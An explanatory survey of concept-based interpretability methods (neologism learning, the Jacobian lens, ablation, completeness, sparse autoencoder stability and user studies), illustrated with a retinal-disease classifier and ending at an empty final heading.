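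The researchers tested three new words on Gemma, a family of language models from Google. The first two each taught Gemma a human concept. One made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length. The other stood for variety, and the researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having guessed the number, whereas random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after 10. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied more and its chance of success rose sharply.

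Only the third word was meant to teach people something about the model. The researchers trained it on the responses that Gemma had rated best and worst, so it stood for Gemma's own notion of a good response. When asked for extremely "good" responses in this sense, Gemma rated its responses only slightly higher than when asked for the opposite, at 3.8 out of 5 on average against 3.2. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and the opposite of a "good" response, it refused to answer. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma rated lowest, which is a minor discovery about the model.

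A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can describe what a new word means. The researchers trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and asked the model, Gemma, what each word meant. They then replaced the word in the instruction with Gemma's description and checked whether the responses changed in the same way. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behavior and the training examples. Long descriptions, which a second model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39 per cent. For one of the words, which made Gemma overuse "like", the description closed only 32 per cent.

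One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. A person checking the list for plausibility would probably have crossed "lack" out. This is the reverse of an interpretability illusion, because the name has the right effect on the model but means nothing to people.

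The researchers chose all seven concepts, so these results don't show that the method can uncover an unknown one. The method also works only with models that take instructions in words, which a retinal classifier can't do. Physicians therefore have to name the classifier's unfamiliar concepts, and describe visual changes that may have no medical term.

### What a language model can put into words

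Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the words and look for the matching directions. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds for each token in a model's vocabulary the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It relies on an average:

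J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the activation at that layer for one token, and h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final. Averaging it over positions in a thousand texts removes effects that occur only in a particular context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

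The Anthropic researchers mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The lens also picked up words the model did not write. While the model copied an unrelated sentence and silently worked out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

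Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25 at once. They recorded how the model represents various concepts and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then repeated the swapping experiment with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

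A model can use information it isn't ready to report. When given a passage about past events, the model continued it in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Someone relying on the model's own words to find out what information it was using would have missed the tense unless they asked about it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain people can report and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The results about naming don't depend on the answer. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so its link to the model's output is partly built in. The comparison between 59 and 5 per cent is more informative because it shows how little the rest of a concept's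 representation contributes to the report.

In a specialist field, the main obstacle is vocabulary. The basic lens has one direction per token, and a model is likely to split a word like "microaneurysm" into several tokens. A doctor using this lens might see only "eye" or "blood" and have to guess the rest. The researchers have extensions for longer words and phrases.

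## Checking that a concept is real, matters and helps people

Even if a doctor has named a direction in the retinal network "haemorrhage" and the name fits new scans well, the network may not use that direction, or it may base most of its decisions on something else. A second run of the algorithm may return different directions. Knowing about the concept also may not help anyone predict what the network will do.

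### Whether the network uses the concept

To find out whether a concept matters, researchers change its strength and see how the output responds. In ablation, they remove the concept. For a concept direction v of length 1, they replace the activation a with

a′ = a − (v · a)v

and run the remaining layers on a′, which has no projection on v. With an SAE, they set the feature's strength to zero. In insertion, they add the concept to inputs that lack it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation and check whether the output changes as the name predicts, as it did with the code-error feature in Claude.

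Ablation identifies concepts that a probe can detect but the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the second is 1 for scans from one make of camera and 0 for all others. A probe can then tell perfectly whether a scan came from that make of camera. But if the score for a grade is twice the first neuron's activation, setting the second neuron to 0 changes the layer's activation from (3, 1) to (3, 0) and leaves the score at 6. Yeh and colleagues point out in their review that even a random direction carries some information about the label. A probe that does somewhat better than chance is therefore weak evidence that a concept matters.

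Correlated concepts cause a related mistake. The review describes a classifier that looks only at an animal's colour, in a collection where 90 per cent of cats are white and 90 per cent of dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" may lie close to the one for "white", so TCAV may report that "cat" matters. The causal concept effect (CaCE) avoids this by changing the concept in the image and leaving everything else alone:

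CaCE = E[f(x) | do(concept present)] − E[f(x) | do(concept absent)]

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, and "do" means that someone sets the concept deliberately. If white animals score 1 and black ones 0, and 90% of cats and 10% of dogs are white, then cats score 0.9 on average and dogs 0.1, a difference of 0.8. Turning each cat into a dog of the same colour changes no scores, so the CaCE is 0. Making such images is hard because it requires either full control over how the images are produced or a generative model that can change one property without changing the others.

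Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated their own images for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, so they had full control over the content. The images show two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks. The two kinds differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the kind of animal, but the background was not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time. Moving the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of the network's predictions, while changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent, the block shape 3.9 per cent and the background 2.6 per cent.

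By this count, block shape matters hardly more than the irrelevant background, but the two differ in the direction of their effect. Changes in block shape accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in the score changes, and changes in the background for less than 1 per cent. An ablation that flips a few predictions is therefore weak evidence without a comparison, such as ablating an irrelevant concept or a random direction.

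The value used to replace a concept's strength also matters. Setting it to zero, like masking part of an image, can give the network values unlike any it has processed before, so if nearly every scan contains some of the concept, the average strength is a safer replacement. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar criticism that tests that remove pixels favour explanation methods that use the same replacement value in their own calculations.

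Ablation can also miss a concept that matters. If the network assigns grade 2 whenever it detects either haemorrhages or microaneurysms, removing one sign from a scan that shows both leaves the grade unchanged. The doctor would have to remove them separately and together to see their effect.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) used insertion in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They then added five phrases typical of one concept at a time to the end of every test review. The average score was originally 0.516, where higher means more positive. It fell to 0.103 with harsh criticism such as "wasting my time" and to 0.364 with milder complaints, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with the two positive concepts. These results fit the concepts well, but any working classifier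 of film reviews would respond to such phrases. Changing the activation along the concept direction would test the direction itself.

Researchers disagree about how well SAE features work for steering. The title of the paper *AxBench* includes the claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and the title of a reply includes the claim that SAEs can win. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions both.

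### Whether the concepts are enough together

Every concept on a list can pass these tests while the list as a whole explains little. To catch this, Yeh and colleagues measure completeness. They compute how strongly each part of an input matches each concept direction and set weak matches to zero. A small network, g, learns to turn these concept scores back into an activation, and the original network's later layers make a prediction from it. The completeness score compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of the full network:

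completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the full network − chance accuracy)

If the full network has an accuracy of 90 per cent, guessing has 10 per cent, and predictions from the concepts alone have 74 per cent, then completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.80. This means the concepts recover four fifths of the network's advantage over guessing.

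The score depends heavily on what counts as chance accuracy. Yeh and colleagues use the accuracy of random predictions. But if 70 per cent of a clinic's scans are healthy, a program that always answers "no disease" is right 70 per cent of the time without using any concepts. A hospital should use this stricter figure of 0.70 as the chance accuracy, which lowers the score of the same concepts to 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20.

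Completeness also reveals concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network raises an alarm when exactly one of two signs is present, and each sign appears independently in half of the scans. Knowing whether one sign is present doesn't help predict the alarm, so each sign alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could easily miss both signs. Moving towards one sign raises the network's alarm score when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so each sign gets a TCAV score of around 0.5.

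For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no network, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the main term of the score is how often someone could correctly guess the network's answer from the concept alone. Suppose 40 per cent of scans show haemorrhages, and the network answers "disease" for 90 per cent of these and for 20 per cent of the rest. The best strategy is to guess "disease" when there are haemorrhages and "healthy" otherwise, which is right in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84 per cent of cases. The paper notes that training g can take a long time.

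A high score doesn't mean that the concepts are meaningful. If a layer has 512 neurons, the projections onto 512 random directions almost certainly contain all the information in the activation, so g could rebuild it and the score would be 1. Even a few concepts can score misleadingly high, because a value like 0.37 for "haemorrhage" may also carry information about other properties of the scan. The analyst should therefore compare the score with that of an equal number of random directions. Because the score measures accuracy against the true labels, predictions made from the concepts may be correct on different scans from the network's own predictions. Someone who wants to understand the network's errors should also check how often the two sets of predictions agree.

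Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to search for concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept directions to raise completeness, while keeping each direction close to the image patches it matches best and far from the other directions. They tested it on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only 5 of which determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the patches that best matched each concept and named the shape those patches shared. They identified all 5 shapes with this algorithm, but on average only 3 to 3.9 with ACE, k-means and PCA when all methods used the same kind of patch. In the film-review network, the algorithm's four concepts had a completeness of 0.97.

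**Dividing the credit.** ConceptSHAP splits the completeness score among the concepts. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit:

sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!] × [η(S and concept i) − η(S)]

Here η is completeness, m is the number of concepts, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out concept i. The factorial factor makes sᵢ the average gain in completeness from adding concept i, over all possible orders of adding the concepts.

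Suppose microaneurysms alone have a completeness of 0.5, haemorrhages alone 0.4, and both together 0.8. Microaneurysms add 0.5 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their credit is the average, 0.45. Haemorrhages add 0.4 or 0.3, so their credit is 0.35. The credits always add up to the completeness of the whole set. In the alarm example, each sign gets a credit of 0.5, although neither is useful alone.

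If the algorithm returns the same concept twice, the two copies share its credit, and both may rank below a less important concept. The values also have to be estimated when there are too many subsets of concepts to measure. In a network for animal photographs, for example, Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets.

In the film reviews, ConceptSHAP gave the milder complaints slightly more credit than the harsh criticism, 0.306 against 0.280, even though inserting harsh phrases had moved the score much further. The two results can differ because ConceptSHAP measures how much of the accuracy depends on a concept, rather than how far inserting it can move the score. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews, which are harder to classify. The four published credits add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so they can't all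 be exact.

### Whether the same concepts would appear again

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers an SAE starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest average similarity. They counted two matched features as shared if their detectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their directions did too. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle.

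In a small language model, Pythia 160M, only 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK, although TopK usually reconstructs activations better.

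A feature with a clear meaning could still be missing from the other SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A hospital that trains one SAE on its retinal network could therefore miss an interpretable feature that another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses.

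A larger study had more reassuring results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the dictionaries were smaller and only the directions had to match.

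The unstable features affected GPT-2 much less than the stable ones did. They were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing them hardly affected the reconstruction and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. These results are averages over ordinary text, however, so a feature for a rare disease could be unstable and still matter.

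Features can also change between runs because more than one set of concepts can fit the activations. Researchers call a set of concepts identifiable if the data and the fitting rule allow only that set, ignoring order. Suppose a layer arranges the days of the week in a circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reproduce every point in the plane of that circle, using at most two directions at a time and no negative weights. Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees work equally well. The closest pairs between the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so two SAEs that learned these sets would share no features by the usual threshold.

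Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of each run lay mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, and this part was similar from run to run even though the individual directions weren't. That part took up about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so we can infer little about which concepts it contains. More practically, the researchers pooled features from several runs, kept the most stable ones and built a new SAE that reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a standard one. A hospital could do the same, provided it checked the discarded features for any that represent rare diseases.

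An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right set of directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as in real data. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The TopK version recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. In an easier test, with all directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

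Changing the data can also change the explanation when people supply the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) examined methods that explain a network using images in which people have labelled concepts. Different image collections led to very different explanations of the same network. The concepts were also often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network relied on them.

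### Whether a random network would do as well

A concept can appear in every run because it is obvious in the data, not because the network has learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on language models whose weights they had randomized. They had a language model name the features, then measured how well each name predicted where its feature was active.

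In many settings, the names for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced the representation of every word with new random noise each time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The names for the random models probably scored well because text is full of recognizable patterns, and even a random network preserves many of them.

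In the random models, though, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automatic naming procedure partly explained them. Either way, a high naming score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. An eye hospital could check by training a second SAE on an untrained copy of its network. If a "haemorrhage" feature appears there too, its clarity reflects the scans more than what the network has learned.

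Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the detectors instead. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the best of these versions scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a labelled concept with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

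The editing result matters most here because it comes from an intervention. Researchers transfer feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. If nearly random directions can do this as well as learned ones, a successful edit doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

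But the third version isn't very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to a right angle apart. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. In another type of SAE, fixing the directions reduced the share of variation explained from 85 to 58 per cent. So training clearly achieves something, although the usual scores can make this hard to see. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

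The scores may be too unreliable for fine comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the tests in SAEBench. Two failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. A gap of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Whether the concepts help people

Most studies with people, such as ACE's intruder test and the matching tests for ICE and HU-MCD, check whether they can recognize a concept. These tests detect concepts that look meaningless, but a person can recognize stripes in a set of pictures without learning anything about how the network will classify the next picture.

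In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated how easily they could find a meaning in the concepts of a network designed to make its calculations traceable. They found the concepts far more interpretable than the network's individual channels. Concepts that had scored poorly when people saw only example images scored higher when people also saw which parts of each image had activated the concept. Some of this rise may be due to chance, since concepts chosen for their low ratings tend to score higher when rated again. The study measured how meaningful the concepts seemed, so it can't show whether people could predict the network's answers.

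A test of prediction can give a very different result. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and used the block animals, which nobody could have known beforehand. Each person saw one of three explanations of the same network, then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to its decisions. The researchers had found the right answers by changing the attributes one at a time. One group saw the simplest explanation, a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the score. The third saw five discovered concepts, each with example images and highlighted regions.

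After removing careless or confused responses, the researchers had 192 participants:

| Explanation | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50. People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. More than four fifths of them thought the irrelevant background mattered, while fewer than half realized that the legs did. The written answers suggest that people struggled because the highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether the network was responding to its colour, shape or posture.

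This result is stronger evidence against one way of finding and showing concepts than against concepts in general. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE to a network whose activations include negative numbers, so they had to give up the restriction that makes NMF's concepts easier to understand. The concepts they showed also correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). Still, a hospital should take the comparison with the sorted images seriously, because those images are easy to produce and worked far better.

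Concepts can help when the question is narrow and the right concepts are on the list. In the captioned-picture experiment, people shown saliency maps had to guess what the network relied on. People shown TCAV scores were almost always right, according to the review by Yeh and colleagues. But only two concepts mattered in that experiment, the picture and the caption, so a score for each nearly answered the question, whereas the doctor has a longer list of concepts to consider.

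Colin and colleagues designed a test that Fel and colleagues later used to evaluate CRAFT. Participants see explanations while they study the network's predictions, but not when they predict its answers for new images. The explanations therefore can't reveal those answers, and participants need to have learned a general rule. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who studied without explanations, combined over three sessions. Another group sees maps that mark eye-catching parts of the image but contain no information about the network, to check whether any highlighting makes people pay closer attention.

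The 1,150 participants in the study by Colin and colleagues saw saliency maps and similar heat maps, not concepts. On the husky and wolf images, the best method raised participants' accuracy in the last session from 63 to 84 per cent. As with CRAFT, explanations helped less on leaves and not at all with difficult errors. The usual measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heat maps would help people, so a hospital can't rely on a technical score instead of a study with its own staff.

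These participants were lay people. Clinicians who test concepts from their own field have knowledge that could make an explanation more useful, but they too can handle only so many concepts. In the studies by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the limit was 32 or fewer, and explanations with more concepts were much less useful in practice. But completeness tends to rise as the list gets longer. The 53 concepts for animal photographs are already too many to show at once, and an SAE may have thousands. The doctor can look at only the most important concepts for one grade, but she should also know how much of the network's accuracy those concepts recover.

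## Choosing between expert hypotheses and automatic discovery

A doctor who wants to understand the retinal network can start from her own list of signs or from the candidates an algorithm returns. Been Kim, one of the inventors of TCAV, argued for starting with the expert's list in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. In her experience, experts in high-stakes fields often know which concepts they care about and would rather test those than receive a set from the model. She described a doctor who treats diabetic retinopathy, who already had many hypotheses about what a network was doing and was excited to hear that she could test them. Kim's team was also working on automatic discovery, but she called having humans in the loop "the crux of interpretability".

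Testing a listed concept takes little work if examples are easy to find. Kim suggested about 20 images for a concept such as fused glands, which pathologists look for when they diagnose cancer. A doctor can also test for flaws, but she has to notice signs of them first. If the network seems to predict cancer whenever a slide has a bluish tint, she can test "blue", and a high score means there is a problem.

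Ghorbani and colleagues, including Kim, argued the opposite the same year when they introduced ACE. They noted that the concepts one could test are unlimited, and that in some settings nobody can say clearly what they are. People may also choose the wrong ones. Since every concept needs labelled examples, testing can't reveal anything that no one has thought to label. They accepted that testing works well for users who have well-defined concepts and the resources to provide examples of them.

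So the choice depends on how often networks rely on something no expert would list, and on whether an algorithm would find it.

### When nobody suspects the problem

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built the flaw into the networks themselves. Kim was a co-author here too. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis of the knee and to recognize dog breeds. In the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that each network had learned to rely on the addition:

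spurious score = P(network predicts the class with the addition | it did not predict the class without it)

If a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to classes other than "before puberty", and adding the tag switches 180 of them to that class, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every addition.

For TCAV, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand and wrist that doctors examine to judge age, such as the finger joints, with 325 images per concept. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the TCAV scores showed that the network relied on it. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the spurious and normal networks, whether they had added the tag, the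 stripes or the blur.

This is a serious problem for one use of an expert's list. Kim suggested in the interview that a doctor can check a model by confirming that it attends to the same things she does. On that check, the network that relied on a hospital tag would have looked much like the sound one. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none, but most hospitals would be less able than the researchers to detect one, because they don't have a sound copy of their network for comparison.

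Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
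|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Their median rating for the normal network was also a point lower than the unwarned TCAV group's, so the warning may have made them more suspicious in general. Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations were less enthusiastic about the spurious network than those who saw none, but they didn't reject it. Kim sums up the study on her website by saying that people can use existing methods to test for the kinds of spurious correlation they know about, but not for those they don't.

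It is unclear whether automatic discovery would have done better. When the researchers ran ACE's segmentation step on the altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE might still find the tag, because a quarter of 50 images would give it about a dozen examples to cluster, but a blurred background is unlikely to form its own segment. The study didn't include NMF on whole images or SAEs, neither of which needs segments. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a list alone than for or against discovery in general.

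*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown spurious correlations, and it can compare all types of explanation. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective after all.

### SAEs and simpler methods on known concepts

An SAE might seem useful even to a doctor who already has a list of signs to look for, because one of its thousands of features may already detect the sign she has in mind. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts chosen in advance in language models.

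*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering with 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 short training texts, half with the concept and half without. The detection task was to recognise the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense, and performance was measured by the area under the curve. The steering task was to make the model work the concept into its answers. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them made it zero.

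| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the best SAE feature for detection, it did nearly as well as the probe. Much of the SAE's poor result therefore came from bad feature labels, as they acknowledge. But someone who has labelled texts can train a probe on them directly, and even counting words did about as well as the best SAE feature.

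The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's weights can separate two sets of examples without pointing in the concept's direction. The difference of averages beat the SAE at both detection and steering.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet sounds happy. They trained some classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They expected features that already match concepts to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. SAE features did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*,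 they admit that promising SAE results misled them at first and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors of harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of request not in the training data. Probes did better than SAEs here too. The team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, partly because of this result.

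Replying a year later in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that poor labels had also limited SAEs' performance in steering. They took labels from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature got a tag as its label if it tended to be active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, but still worse than a simple written instruction.

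However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts beforehand. Jørgensen and Hansen's newer result therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept a user needs. People also supplied the labels, and avoiding that work is supposed to be the main advantage of SAEs.

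For the signs on her list, the doctor should use a probe to check whether a layer contains the concept and a difference of averages to find its direction. These simpler methods are the sensible default, but the comparisons used text, so she should repeat them on scans.

### Concepts that nobody can name beforehand

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but think they concern only half of what SAEs could do. In detection and steering, someone specifies a concept and the method acts on it, whereas in discovery the method is used to find the concept. A familiar concept still counts as unknown if its relevance to the question is unknown. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

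One proposed reason SAEs do worse than probes at detection is that an SAE only approximates the activation, so it loses some of the information a probe could use. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody has labelled.

The paper's main evidence comes from two studies. The first, led by Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, examined which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome and had a language model name them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. In the second study, Lindsey and others used a method closely related to SAEs to examine how a language model writes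 a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". The model had apparently chosen the rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed the features supported this.

Peng and colleagues also point out that once someone has named a discovered concept, people can label the data for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, even if the feature that suggested it is unreliable. Suppose a feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, but it is active on only half of the surprising ones. It would be useless as a detector, but a researcher who labels every headline for surprise will still get the right answer.

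This is a good argument, but the test protects only against false discoveries. It can't check a concept that is missing from the features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, three of the four types of SAE recovered less than a tenth of the true directions. To explain a network, the doctor also has to change the concept, not just label it, and see how the network responds.

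Simple methods can also match SAEs at discovery. Kantamneni and Engels used SAEs to find spurious correlations and faulty datasets, and got similar results without them. SAEs therefore don't divide as neatly into success on unknown concepts and failure on known ones as Peng and colleagues suggest. Peng and colleagues discuss two other objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. Others think the distinction is too strict because SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts. Later work by Jørgensen and Hansen gives the second objection some support.

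The evidence for automatic discovery is promising but narrow. It comes mostly from studies on text, and one of the two main studies shares a lead author with the paper that relies on it. The evidence justifies using SAEs to generate candidates, but an empty result from an SAE is no reason to believe that a network has no hidden flaws.

### How the two routes compare

| | Expert's list | Automatic discovery |
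|---|---|---|
| Labelling cost | From about 20 to over 300 examples per concept, before the first test | None for the search, but confirming a named candidate needs labels |
| Expert time | Choosing concepts and collecting examples | Inspecting and naming candidates, including duplicates and some with no clear meaning |
| Coverage | Only what experts think of and can illustrate | Wider, but rare signs and poorly segmented ones may be missing |
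| Confirmation bias | Experts test what they expect and may stop when it scores well | Experts may see a familiar sign in an ambiguous candidate |
| Statistical control | Easy, because the number of tests is known beforehand | Difficult, because analysts pick the best of thousands of candidates |
| Typical error | Missing a spurious concept that nobody listed | Accepting a concept with the wrong name or no influence on the network |

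The two approaches differ less in labelling work than they seem to. At 325 images per concept, an expert's list of eight signs needs 2,600 examples. Automatic discovery also requires labelling, but only once there are a few candidates worth confirming. An expert can limit her list to signs she can act on, while an algorithm may return hundreds of accurate but useless distinctions.

Extending either method can't correct its typical error. The doctor could test every joint in the hand and never find the hospital tag. A larger dictionary might include a feature for the tag, but it would also include more features that look important by chance. Wu and colleagues, whose results are among the least favorable to SAEs, say that the two methods can complement each other.

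### A combined procedure

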